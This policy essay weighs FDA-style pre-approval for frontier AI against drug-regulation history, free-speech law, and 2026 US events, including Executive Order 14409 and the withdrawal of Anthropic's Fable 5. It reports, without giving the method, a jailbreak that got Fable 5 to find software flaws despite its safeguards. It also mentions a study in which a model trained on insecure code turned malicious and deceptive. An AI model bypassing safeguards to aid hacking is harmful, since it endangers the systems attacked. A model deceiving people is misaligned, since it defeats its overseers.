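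A quick test that catches only obvious dangers could still be worth its cost. In the earlier example, a four-week review that caught half of all severe flaws broke even at a harm of $164 billion. A one-week review that cost the same $20 million but caught only one severe flaw in ten would break even at $220 billion. If the quick test also led officials to reject 2 percent of good models, the break-even harm would rise to about $430 billion. False alarms would do less damage if a failed test led to a longer examination instead of automatic rejection.

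## Individual choice and freedom of speech

Even an agency with perfect tests would have to decide how much risk is acceptable. Some opponents of an approval regime think the person who takes the risk should make that decision. Philosophers and patients developed this argument about medicines long before anyone applied it to AI.

### The argument for letting patients decide

An American adult may refuse a treatment that would save her life, but she may not buy a medicine that the FDA hasn't approved. The philosopher Jessica Flanigan thinks these rules contradict each other. In Cato Unbound's *Respect Patients' Choices to Self-Medicate* (2017), she gives three reasons why doctors need a patient's informed consent. Respecting patients' choices probably improves health on balance, because it builds trust and protects people from abuse. Patients usually know better than doctors what is good for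 their lives as a whole. And people have a right to decide what happens to their own bodies, even if they decide badly. Flanigan argues that all three apply equally to a patient choosing a drug.

The second reason challenges approval most directly. An FDA reviewer can measure how often a drug causes blindness, but no measurement can show whether two more years of life are worth that risk. Patients would disagree about this, yet the agency decides for all of them. Flanigan would therefore keep the agency's assessments but drop the ban on unapproved drugs. Officials would certify drugs, and insurers could refuse to pay for uncertified ones. For some dangerous drugs, pharmacists could check that the buyer was competent to choose.

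The bioethicist Craig Klugman replied in Cato Unbound's *Often, Doctor Knows Best* (2017) that patients can't make an informed choice without information from large trials. Patients can't run such trials themselves, and companies that already complain about their cost would probably do less testing if it were optional. He added that drug marketing sways even doctors, so sick people without medical training are unlikely to resist it.

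Klugman's point about trials is hard to answer. Doctors couldn't warn heart patients about encainide, for example, until a trial revealed the danger. Certification would work only if enough insurers, doctors and patients insisted on it to keep companies paying for trials.

### AIDS activists and faster approval

On 11 October 1988, about 1,500 people protested at the FDA's headquarters to demand faster research and approval of AIDS drugs, according to the ACT UP Oral History Project's *Seize Control of the FDA*. ACT UP, the AIDS Coalition to Unleash Power, led the protest. The agency had already begun to yield, approving AZT in 1987, less than two years after the drug's maker applied to start human trials. *The FDA and the Rise of the Empowered Patient in Twenty-First Century* (Grossman, 2015) describes the faster routes that the FDA created over the next few years.

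| Route | Year | What it allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment IND | 1987 | Seriously ill patients without a good alternative could take an experimental drug that might work |
| Subpart E | 1988, eight days after the protest | The FDA could approve drugs for life-threatening diseases after phase 2 |
| Parallel track | First used in 1989, final policy in 1992 | Patients who couldn't join a trial could take the drug while the trial continued |
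| Accelerated approval | 1992 | The FDA could approve a drug on an early measure, such as immune cell counts, that was reasonably likely to predict a real benefit |

Some activists soon concluded that drug companies were exploiting the new routes. Harrington (1996), in *Access Versus Answers*, gives the example of Roche's drug ddC. In the only solid clinical study, twice as many patients died in the first year on ddC alone as on AZT. The FDA still granted accelerated approval for using the two drugs together, on weak evidence that the combination helped. Roche promised follow-up studies but, according to Harrington, never carried them out.

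In June 1994, Harrington's organisation, the Treatment Action Group, and three others asked the FDA not to invite an early application for Roche's next AIDS drug, saquinavir. Fewer than 300 patients had taken it, for less than six months. Other activists were furious. But Roche then expanded one of its main trials from 1,500 patients to 3,000. Abbott ran a trial that the group had designed, and in 1996 the company reported that adding its drug ritonavir to older drugs halved the risk of death over six months in people with advanced AIDS. Harrington is defending his own campaign, but patients got much clearer evidence than they had for ddC.

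A veteran of ACT UP expresses a similar regret in The Nation's *Patient Rights Groups Are Learning the Wrong Lessons From ACT UP*. Opponents of regulation took up the early slogan "the FDA is killing us", though the movement had come to demand "Access AND answers". The writer argues that permission to sell is the only reward the FDA can offer a company for finishing its studies. Companies often fail to finish the research they promise after approval, which supports this view.

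AIDS activists never fully settled whether a dying person should have to forgo a drug so that researchers could learn if it worked. In *AIDS Activists, FDA Regulation, and the Amendment of America's Drug Constitution*, Grossman argues that this ambivalence, shared by the wider public, helped preserve the FDA's power over new drugs. The parallel track was the most successful compromise, since it let thousands of people take a drug while others took part in trials. An AI regulator could likewise let hospitals use a new model under supervision while testers were still examining it.

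### Dying patients in court

In 2001, Abigail Burroughs, a 21-year-old with head and neck cancer, campaigned to get the experimental drug Erbitux. She died that June. *Going “social” to access experimental and potentially life-saving treatment* calls her campaign a turning point for patient advocacy. The campaign led to the founding of the Abigail Alliance, which sued the FDA, claiming that terminally ill patients with no approved treatment left had a constitutional right to drugs that had passed phase 1 trials.

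A divided panel of the federal appeals court in Washington agreed in 2006. The following year the full court ruled against the Alliance by eight votes to two, according to FDA Law Blog's *D.C. Circuit Court Rules in Abigail Alliance Case* (2007). The Constitution doesn't mention a right to medicine, and courts protect an unlisted right as fundamental only if it is "deeply rooted in this Nation's history and tradition". Judge Thomas Griffith (2007), writing for the majority in *Abigail Alliance v. von Eschenbach*, found no such tradition of access to experimental drugs. The court therefore asked only whether the FDA's policy had a rational basis, according to SCOTUSblog. It held that protecting patients, even dying ones, from potentially unsafe drugs was reason enough. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

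The ruling left Congress free to give patients the access to unapproved drugs that the court would not. Since 1987 the FDA had run an expanded access programme, in which it reviewed requests for such drugs. *The Role of the Food and Drug Administration in Drug Development* explains that the Right to Try Act of May 2018 lets patients with life-threatening illnesses bypass the FDA and take a drug that has completed phase 1 trials. But the Act does not require the manufacturer to supply the drug.

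The Abigail Alliance case also weakens one possible constitutional challenge to AI approval. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) applies the same historical test and finds no fundamental right to technological innovation. If a dying patient has no constitutional right to a drug that has passed phase 1, a person probably has no constitutional right to an unapproved AI model either, unless the model counts as speech.

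### When the user bears the risk, and when others do

The ethical argument for choice is strongest when a model gives advice. Suppose a tenant who can't afford a lawyer asks a model how to fight an eviction. If the answer is wrong, she bears most of the loss, and she knows better than any agency what her alternatives are. Ross Marchand of the Taxpayers Protection Alliance, an advocacy group, warns in *Trump should keep AI free from bureaucratic control* (Washington Examiner, 2026) that a cautious agency might block models that give professional advice, either on a hunch that they would one day mislead someone or for fear of upsetting professional licensing boards.

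This is a prediction, though it fits the incentives of officials who get more blame for bad approvals than for delays. The tenant still needs to know how often the model gets housing law wrong, so Klugman's objection applies here too. Respect for her choice is a reason to make developers test their models and publish the results, and to let her use the model once she has seen those results.

Advice can also affect people who never asked for it. A parent may ask about a child's fever, and a patient who takes the wrong antibiotic can breed resistant bacteria that infect others. Flanigan accepts limits in such cases. According to Anomaly's review of her book *Pharmaceutical Freedom*, she supports regulating antibiotics and vaccines because people would otherwise predictably inflict serious harm on others without their consent. He compares this to firing bullets into the air over London on New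 Year's Eve.

The argument for individual choice is weakest when a model could help someone carry out a cyberattack or release a pathogen. Patients in a hacked hospital and victims of an epidemic never agreed to the risk, so even a committed opponent of drug approval has a reason to accept controls on a model that makes such attacks much easier.

Antibiotics are an imperfect comparison, though. Each misuse of an antibiotic adds a little to resistance, whereas almost everyone who uses an AI model will never attack anyone. Withholding the model restricts millions of people because of what a few might do. Governments restrict explosives for the same reason, so this isn't a decisive objection. But we can't tell from Flanigan's principle how many harmless users may lose access to stop one attacker.

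The same general-purpose model can advise the tenant and help the attacker, so it falls on both sides of this line. If an agency rejects the model because of what it can do with pathogens, the tenant also loses her legal advice. The agency could instead approve the model on condition that it refuses dangerous requests, but that would protect the tenant's choice only as long as the safeguards withstood jailbreaks. A model that sends messages or moves money for its user also exposes strangers to its mistakes, even when the user means no harm.

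Flanigan argues that informed adults can consent to the dangers of an unapproved drug, while nobody consents to the dangers of drug regulation. With frontier AI, consent is often missing both from people harmed by a model's release, such as victims of an epidemic, and from people harmed by a delay, such as patients waiting for a better diagnosis. Consent alone can't settle that conflict, so someone has to weigh the two harms. Anomaly suggests asking whether a rule benefits most people most of the time, so that everyone would have reason to accept it in advance. Building codes and traffic laws could pass that test, even though they also cause some people to die and others to live.

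### Other people who lose a choice

An American licensing agency would also decide which AI models people in other countries can use, though they can't vote for the government that appoints its officials. Foreign nationals living in the United States can lose access too, as they did in 2026 when the government restricted Anthropic's Fable 5.

Small developers would have fewer models to build on while they waited for new ones to be approved. A university lab that trained a powerful model might need a licence before it could share its work with other researchers. An exemption for smaller developers would solve that problem, but it wouldn't help researchers who wanted to study a large lab's unapproved model.

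Users of open-weight models may have the most to lose. Developers of these models publish the weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, so that anyone can download and run it. Users can keep their data private, modify the model and go on using a version they like after the developer has replaced it. But they can also remove its safeguards, and the agency can't enforce conditions on copies it can't see. A cautious agency might therefore let a company offer a model through its own website but not let it publish the weights.

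### Prior restraint

American courts let governments punish some speech, such as libel, after publication. They are much more reluctant to allow prior restraint, in which the government blocks speech before it is published. A censor's mistake is hard to expose because the public never sees the blocked speech, much as patients may never learn about a drug that the FDA wrongly refused.

In 1971 the Supreme Court let the New York Times publish the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Mark and Scher read the case to mean that the government may forbid publication only if it is certain to cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage. In a rare exception, a federal judge in 1979 stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how to build a hydrogen bomb. The government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar material.

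Licensing is a milder form of prior restraint, since it requires permission instead of imposing a ban. The leading case on it, *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), concerned films. Maryland required cinemas to submit every film to a board of censors, and Ronald Freedman showed one without doing so. The Supreme Court threw out his conviction because the state's procedure lacked three safeguards:

1. The censor must bear the burden of proving that the law doesn't protect the film.
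2. The censor must, within a short fixed period, either issue a licence or go to court to stop the showing.
3. The court must decide quickly.

Mark and Scher add a requirement from another case, that the law must set clear standards for granting or refusing a licence.

Drug approval reverses the first two safeguards, because the company bears the burden of proof and the FDA can block a drug by not deciding. A licensing law that met the *Freedman* requirements would look more like the FDA's 30-day rule for human trials.

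### Whether an AI model is speech

According to Out of Control, an approval process for "speech-generating tools" sounds a lot like an unconstitutional prior restraint. The essay cites no case for this, but one from the 1990s offers some support.

Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle. Export rules treated encryption software as a weapon, so he needed a government licence to publish the program online. He sued, arguing that code was a way for researchers to communicate. A district court agreed. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a panel of the federal appeals court in San Francisco also agreed, finding that the licensing system lacked the *Freedman* safeguards. The appeals court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before the judges could decide it again, so *Bernstein* is not a binding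 precedent.

Mark and Scher, who favour approval for dangerous models, think the First Amendment probably protects some parts of an AI system and not others. Engineers write training algorithms in code that other people can read and discuss, so those algorithms resemble Snuffle, the encryption program in *Bernstein*. A model's weights are trillions of numbers that instruct a machine, and no person can read them as an argument. Mark and Scher compare them to object code, the machine-readable form of a program. The *Bernstein* panel ruled only on source code, which people can read, and left object code open, so Mark and Scher overstate the ruling when they say the judges refused to protect object code.

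They expect courts to protect much of the text a model produces, because a person is using it to say something or choosing to read it. The Supreme Court has protected Americans' right to receive even foreign propaganda. Users could therefore argue for choice on constitutional grounds, claiming that a licensing agency was interfering with what they may read.

First Amendment protection wouldn't necessarily make licensing illegal. Courts are stricter with laws that restrict a particular subject than with neutral rules, such as a limit on loudspeakers at night. A law aimed at a subject must be narrowly tailored to a compelling purpose, whereas a neutral rule needs only a substantial connection to an important purpose and doesn't require the *Freedman* safeguards. Mark and Scher expect an AI licensing law to include both kinds of rule. A test of whether a model seeks power targets its conduct,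 while a test of whether it gives instructions for a biological weapon targets the content of its answers.

Defenders of content tests rely on *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court allowed the government to stop a charity from training designated terrorist groups in peaceful ways to resolve conflicts. The government didn't have to show that the groups were about to attack the United States. But the comparison is loose, because the charity intended to work directly with those groups, whereas an AI developer offers its model to the public.

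Other rulings give them firmer support. Courts have upheld a prosecution for exporting software that simulates nuclear reactors, a registration requirement for sellers of automated trading software, and restrictions on computer files for making untraceable guns. These courts disagreed about whether software is speech, but all found the government's reasons for regulating it strong enough.

Mark and Scher concede that a test can affect speech without targeting it. In one experiment, researchers trained a model to write insecure code, and it became malicious and deceptive in unrelated conversations. Training a model to pass a government test could similarly change what it says about politics. Mark and Scher think a better understanding of training would reduce this problem, but an agency that started licensing now would lack that understanding.

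Mark and Scher conclude that an approval regime would probably survive a constitutional challenge, partly because they think it would include the necessary safeguards. But in the system they describe, companies must demonstrate safety before getting permission, which conflicts with *Freedman* unless a court treats the law as neutral. The claim that licensing is an unconstitutional prior restraint is therefore much stronger against a licence with vague standards and no deadline than against licensing in general.

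As of September 2025, the Supreme Court had not decided whether software is speech or whether the First Amendment protects the output of AI models. No court had decided whether a law requiring a licence to release a model is a prior restraint.

### How long an agency needs to write its rules

A president probably can't create an AI licensing agency by executive order. Since *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), courts have required clear permission from Congress before an agency decides a question of major economic or political importance. Mark and Scher find that no existing agency has such permission for AI models. NIST, the standards institute that houses CAISI, can set only voluntary standards. President Biden based his 2023 reporting requirement on the Defense Production Act, which is meant to secure supplies for national defence and is a weak basis for keeping a product off the market.

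Even an agency with clear authority would have to make its rules slowly. A White House office can take up to 90 days to review a proposed rule. The public then usually has 30 to 60 days to comment, and the final version may need another 90 days of review. These steps could take up to 240 days, not counting the time needed to write the rule and answer the comments.

The Paperwork Reduction Act adds a separate process when an agency asks ten or more people or companies the same questions. Mark and Scher say this process can take up to 208 days, though the steps they list total 268.

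| Step in approving an information request | Days |
|---|---|
| Approval of the first public notice | 60 |
| Publication of the first notice | 4 |
| Public comment | 60 |
| Approval of the second notice | 60 |
| Publication of the second notice | 4 |
| Preparation of the submission | 10 |
| Review and delivery to the White House budget office | 10 |
| The budget office's own review | 60 |
| **Total** | **268** |

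That is more than twice the 18 weeks that GPT-5 spent as OpenAI's leading model. The agency would have to repeat the process only when it changed its questions, not for every application, but new kinds of models could force it to change them often. Fewer than ten companies may build frontier models, but that wouldn't by itself exempt the agency, because federal regulations presume that a question put to a whole industry reaches at least ten.

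An AI company could demand a hearing before regulators withdrew its licence. In *Bell v. Burson* (1971), the Supreme Court ruled that Georgia couldn't suspend an uninsured driver's licence after an accident without first holding a hearing on whether he might be liable. However, courts let officials act before a hearing when the danger is immediate, as when officials seize diseased food.

Mark and Scher want Congress to exempt an AI agency from White House reviews, public comment periods and paperwork rules. Those procedures also protect the companies the agency regulates. Londoño (2026) opposes FDA-style approval in *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI*, but argues that a formal system created by Congress would at least have to publish its reasons and allow appeals. He worries that officials could otherwise punish companies they dislike, particularly when the product helps people express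 themselves. An agency with Mark and Scher's exemptions could update its tests much sooner, but outsiders would have less chance to challenge a bad test before it kept a model off the market.

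## From voluntary testing to Executive Order 14409

In April 2026 the White House told Anthropic that it opposed a plan to give more companies access to one of Anthropic's models. No federal law or executive order then covered the release of frontier models. About five weeks later President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up a voluntary procedure for developers. Opponents of an FDA-style regime often warn that voluntary testing will become compulsory approval, and the events of that spring partly support them.

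### Testing from 2023 to 2025

President Biden's order of 30 October 2023 required developers of the largest models to report safety test results to the government. The Commerce Department set up a US AI Safety Institute, which could not require anyone to submit a model. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* announced the institute's first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024. The institute would get major new models before and after their release and planned to suggest safety improvements. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the agreements did not provide for publishing test results.

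Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. That ended the compulsory reporting, but the voluntary agreements continued. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He said that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation, and that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards", according to MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept Ditches Safety in AISI Rebrand*.

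CAISI was poorly prepared for an emergency. In January 2026, Congress gave it up to $10 million to expand. That spring, Goldman reports, the administration dismissed CAISI's new director, former Anthropic employee Collin Burns, after a few days in the job. Chris Fall, an Energy Department official from Trump's first term, took over at the end of April.

### The refusal to widen access to Mythos

Anthropic had already announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, but considered the model's hacking skills too dangerous for public release. It gave access to a small group that included Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Nvidia, in a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could repair important software before attackers had a similar tool. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the Federal Reserve's chair, Jerome Powell, called Wall Street's chief executives to an urgent meeting about the model, according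 to *Trump says he's calling off widely anticipated order to rein in AI* (Binkley and O'Brien, 2026).

The government also wanted to use Mythos, although the Pentagon had recently labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to let the military use its technology without conditions. Amodei went to the White House on 17 April, and both sides described the meeting warmly.

Anthropic then proposed adding about 70 organisations to the programme, for a total of roughly 120. At the end of April the Wall Street Journal reported that the White House objected. Officials cited security and a shortage of computing power, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic's plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. Anthropic disputed the second reason. "Compute is not a constraint," a spokesperson said in Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026), adding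 that the company was still talking to the government about bringing in more organisations.

Zvi Mowshowitz called the refusal an order, although The Next Web says officials told Anthropic they disagreed with its plan. Mowshowitz doubted that the White House had the legal authority to stop the expansion, but thought Anthropic was wise to comply because nobody knew what would happen if it didn't. He cites Neil Chilson, a critic of AI regulation, as saying that this refusal did little harm but set a worrying precedent, because informal decisions can favour well-connected companies even more than formal rules do. Mowshowitz was less sure that it did little harm. The European Union was pressing Anthropic to let important European companies in, and he wondered whether officials were protecting security or punishing Europe.

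This was de facto approval on a small scale. Anthropic had already decided not to release Mythos to the public, so officials were blocking only a larger private programme. But the 70 organisations wanted to use the model to find flaws in their own systems, and the block presumably left some of those flaws unfixed for longer. If criminals later exploited one, the victim could not trace the attack to the officials' decision. A licensing agency can make the same mistake, but it would normally have to give the applicant a decision and a reason.

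### From vetting to voluntary access

On 4 May the New York Times reported that the administration was considering an executive order on AI oversight. Bloomberg Government's *White House Weighs AI Working Group, Model Testing, NYT Reports* (2026) describes a plan for a working group on AI, with government review of new models as one proposal. Some officials wanted the government to see models first but not be able to block them, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). Politico reported a day later that the White House had floated a stricter version, in which companies would need approval before releasing a model.

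CAISI announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May. NIST said it had also renegotiated the older agreements, and the new ones allowed testing in classified settings. Within days CAISI staff were told, without explanation, to take down the page about the agreements, according to a source quoted in Axios' *AI executive action stalled by infighting* (2026).

On 6 May, Kevin Hassett told Fox Business that the White House was studying a possible order on future models that might "create vulnerabilities". Bloomberg Government's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026) quotes him as saying that companies would release these models "after they've been proven safe, just like an FDA drug". The idea was still under study and would cover only some models. But the comparison had substance, because requiring proof of safety before release is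 the central feature of drug approval.

White House chief of staff Susie Wiles wrote on X that night that the administration was "not in the business of picking winners and losers", according to Bloomberg Government's *Top Trump Aide Says Administration Won't Pick Winners in AI Race* (2026). David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, said the real danger was that Chinese and other models would gain advanced hacking skills within about six months, so the United States should strengthen its own systems. Hassett later told CNBC that nobody wanted "a giant new bureaucracy to approve AIs".

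None of these statements ruled out approval by an existing agency. A rule requiring every leading lab to prove its model safe wouldn't pick winners, at least on paper. CAISI or the National Security Agency (NSA), which runs electronic spying and protects military networks, could apply such a rule without a new bureaucracy.

The order that officials prepared for Trump to sign on 21 May was much milder than Hassett's remark had suggested. Görgen (2026), in *Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal*, describes a leaked draft that would have let developers voluntarily give the government access to certain models for 90 days before launch. The draft already included a clause saying that it did not create any licensing requirement. Trump called off the signing hours beforehand, saying the order "could have been a blocker" and that he didn't want to endanger America's lead over China. Görgen cites reports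 that Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and Sacks had each spoken to him between the previous evening and that morning.

Trump's worry makes sense only if companies would have felt obliged to use the voluntary process. Ninety days is almost as long as the 14 weeks between the releases of GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, but a lab that felt free to refuse would not lose that time.

On 2 June, 12 days after cancelling the ceremony, Trump signed a revised version in private. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a lobbying firm's analysis, identifies two notable changes. The window shrank from 90 days to 30, although some people in the industry had wanted 14, and the Secretary of Commerce joined the list of officials to consult. Sean Cooksey, a BGR managing director and former counsel to Vice President Vance, thought Sacks had won the battle over timing but "lost the war".

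### What the order says about frontier models

Section 3 of the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), deals with frontier models. It gives the Treasury, the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, 60 days to develop a classified way of measuring models' "advanced cyber capabilities". The agencies must also decide how capable a model has to be to count as a "covered frontier model". A model that could help someone make a biological virus but was bad at hacking would not be covered.

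The director of the NSA makes "such a determination" after consulting other officials. Read strictly, this phrase refers to where the threshold lies, and the order never states who applies the threshold to a particular model. The law firm Arnold & Porter, in *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026), interprets the phrase as giving the NSA the final decision on individual models too. That is the natural reading, since the order gives the job to nobody else. The order doesn't mention CAISI, which has experience testing models, and gives CAISI's parent body, NIST, only a consulting role.

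Görgen, a Brazilian policy adviser writing about the May draft, thought the choice of the NSA was the deepest departure from the FDA model. The FDA seeks public comment on its rules, and companies can challenge its decisions in court. An intelligence agency works in secret, and its job is to protect the United States rather than users in São Paulo or Lagos. The Democratic congressman Jim Himes said it would be "insane" for intelligence agencies not to see advanced models early. They may well need early access to defend government networks, but that doesn't make them the right people to set a safety threshold for everyone else.

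Under the order, developers may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The public may have to wait longer, and the order does not limit how long the partners can have the model to themselves. News reports often incorrectly described the 30 days as the period before public release.

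| Stage | What the order settles | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding whether a model is covered | The NSA director sets the threshold, using a classified benchmark | How quickly officials must answer, and how a developer can object |
| Government access | It lasts up to 30 days, and the developer may decline | What happens if officials find a serious danger |
| Early access for trusted partners | The developer and the government choose them together | Who decides if they disagree, and how long this stage lasts |
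| Public release | The developer needs no licence under this section | Whether a developer would release a model over officials' objections |

The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) warns that the order's lack of deadlines could make planning hard for developers. Officials will share their assessments only "as appropriate", so a developer may not learn enough to argue that its model falls below the threshold. The order also calls for trusted partners to be chosen jointly. Anthropic and the White House disagreed over this choice in the Mythos dispute, and the order gives them a place to discuss it but no way to settle a disagreement.

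The order still lacks the main parts of an approval regime. Developers don't have to submit anything, officials don't have to reach a verdict, and no test result legally prevents a release. Section 3(c) adds that nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for AI models.

This clause prevents officials from citing section 3 as their authority for a licence, but it doesn't stop them from using another law, and section 5 preserves whatever powers agencies already have. *New AI Executive Order*, by the law firm Jenner & Block, therefore goes too far in describing the clause as an explicit prohibition. Section 5 also gives nobody a right to enforce the order in court, so a developer that felt forced into testing couldn't sue on the basis of 3(c), though it might have a case under other law. The clause takes little power from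 the president, because he probably couldn't have created a licensing agency by executive order anyway.

### How a request can become a requirement

Before June, a government that wanted compulsory review would have had to design a test, choose a threshold and arrange secure access to models. Once officials carry out the order, all three will be in place, and Congress could make review compulsory with a short law. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) calls the order voluntary in form but notes how much institutional machinery it builds.

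Supporters of compulsory review expect the same thing and welcome it. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) praises the order for laying the groundwork for a mandatory regime but regrets that it stops there. Arnold & Porter predicts more cautiously that voluntary standards may later become requirements in regulation or government contracts.

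Jessica Tillipman, a government procurement expert whom Mowshowitz quotes, argues that the government can get much the same result as a testing law by making cooperation on testing a condition of selling to federal agencies. The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic shows that officials will use this kind of pressure, though that dispute was about military use of the company's models, not testing. But Anthropic did not give in, and within about two months the White House was drafting guidance to help agencies get around the Pentagon's designation of the company, because the agencies wanted its new models. Tillipman replied that the other companies had accepted the government's terms. Her argument is therefore strongest when a company needs federal business more than agencies need its model.

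A company may also take part because refusing would look bad. Suppose one model in a hundred is dangerous, and half the developers of dangerous models refuse testing. If 5 percent of the developers of safe models also refuse, about 9 percent of the untested models are dangerous. If only 1 percent of the developers of safe models refuse, the share rises to about 34 percent. A refusal becomes more suspicious as other companies join, even if the company that refuses hasn't changed. These numbers are invented, and developers may not know whether their models are dangerous, but the effect doesn't depend on the exact figures.

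By May 2026, AI developers were under some pressure to accept voluntary testing. Google, Microsoft and xAI had joined Anthropic and OpenAI in making agreements with CAISI, and Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode publicly asked why Meta had none. Sources at the labs told Axios that they were cooperating partly to avoid "more draconian steps". After the order, *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework for AI Oversight and Cybersecurity*, an analysis on the legal site Mondaq, suggested that taking part might be close to mandatory in practice, because a company that refused would risk its reputation and attract national security scrutiny. The order's promises to protect trade secrets and other confidential information add to this pressure by removing one of the better reasons to refuse.

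An emergency could turn that pressure into law. The administration came to office promising to remove such controls, yet it signed the order only eight weeks after Mythos was announced. Jenner & Block expects the debate over mandatory review to return if AI contributes to a major cyberattack. Officials would then need to act quickly, and the NSA's benchmark would be the most convenient tool, even if it measured the wrong danger. Drug law offers a precedent. The 1962 law followed thalidomide, but it is best known for requiring proof that drugs work, which was not the problem with thalidomide.

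All four pressures make compulsory review more likely, but they don't show that it is inevitable. The evidence that companies felt unable to refuse comes mostly from lawyers' predictions and unnamed sources. The refusal over Mythos is firmer evidence, but it doesn't fit the usual account of voluntary testing gradually becoming compulsory, because officials stopped Anthropic before they had a benchmark, a threshold or an executive order. So declining to build a testing system may not protect developers from a government veto.

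### Why testing might stay voluntary

UK AISI has tested models before release since its early days, but developers can still decline testing. The New York Times nevertheless presented Britain as a country with formal government review, and the Abundance Institute attacked "UK-style pre-approval" based on that report. Mowshowitz corrected them both, writing that labs give UK AISI access because they find its tests useful.

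The American record before the Mythos dispute was similar. The first agreements had been in place for about 20 months, and CAISI's findings had only informed people, without affecting whether a company could release a model. Mowshowitz thinks the tests had not noticeably slowed releases either. The Congressional Research Service reads the new order as broadly continuing this voluntary approach. It worries that important developers might decline to take part and leave gaps in coverage, which is the opposite of the problem Sacks feared.

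Compulsory rules can also be short-lived. Biden's reporting requirement lasted less than 15 months, and the voluntary agreements made under him outlasted it. This suggests that requirements set by executive order are easy to remove. A requirement passed by Congress would be harder to remove.

But Britain has less power over the companies it tests. Most leading developers are American, and they don't depend on the British government for permission to operate or for a large share of their sales. If UK AISI tried to block a release, an American lab could stop cooperating. The US government has more ways to respond to a refusal, so labs may be less free to decline its voluntary schemes. Also, only a few years have passed. American drug law took 32 years to move from acting against products already on sale to reviewing them before sale, so a similar shift in AI would barely have started.

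### Rules written in advance

Mowshowitz has a different answer to people who oppose even modest rules for fear of where they will lead. He argues that refusing to prepare led to the improvised vetoes of 2026. Opponents of regulation had spent years attacking anyone who proposed an orderly system, and organisations that drafted model bills were "essentially run out of town on a rail". When Mythos appeared, officials thought they had to act but had no agreed way to do so. In his view, the real alternative to rules that people had time to debate was rules that officials made up under pressure.

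The Mythos episode fits this account well. A law could have set out who may object to a wider release, on what grounds and for how long, and given Anthropic a way to appeal. Chilson opposes pre-approval, but his complaint about arbitrary decisions is in effect an argument for the same safeguards.

It is less clear that the earlier proposals would have helped. Biden's order required developers to report their test results but had no procedure for deciding which companies should get early access to a dangerous model. If Trump had kept it, officials would probably have known more about Mythos and might have had more staff, but they would still have had to improvise the decision about the 70 organisations. Even formal procedures restrain officials only if a court or Congress will enforce them, and the June order expressly creates no rights that a developer could enforce.

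Mowshowitz doesn't deny that voluntary testing may lead to compulsory review, and he wants Congress to prepare for it. Sacks and Castro think the country can avoid compulsory review, but that every new benchmark makes this harder. People who share their goal still have to explain what officials should do when the next model like Mythos arrives. The order gave officials a partial answer in June, but by mid-month Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* (2026) described "case-by-case interventions without clear rules".

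## What happened when governments held models back

President Trump signed an order that disclaimed any licensing requirement for AI models. Ten days later, his administration required a licence for two Anthropic models, and the company took both offline. Two weeks after that, officials asked OpenAI to hold back one of its models. Before these cases, the American debate over approval had relied mostly on forecasts and the history of drug regulation.

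### Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 had strong protections against misuse for hacking, and anyone could use it. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small number of Project Glasswing partners could use it.

Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, soon found a way of phrasing requests that got Fable 5 to identify software flaws despite its safeguards, and they told Anthropic. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that the matter reached the White House almost by accident. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding during a call with officials about something else, and they urged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening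 or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

On Friday the administration told Anthropic to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the models. A source familiar with the company told Herrera and Nolan that officials set a 90-minute deadline and had given no earlier warning. Anthropic argued that other public models could do the same things. At 5:21 p.m. it received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring a licence to provide either model to anyone abroad or to any foreign national in the United States. Anthropic faced criminal and civil penalties for doing so without one. Both models were offline by 10 p.m.

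Americans lost access too, although the licence requirement did not apply to them. Under the "deemed export" rule, giving a controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it, and this covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it could only be sure of complying by shutting everyone out.

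Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might deploy the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that he had given no specific details of the danger, and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of one narrow jailbreak.

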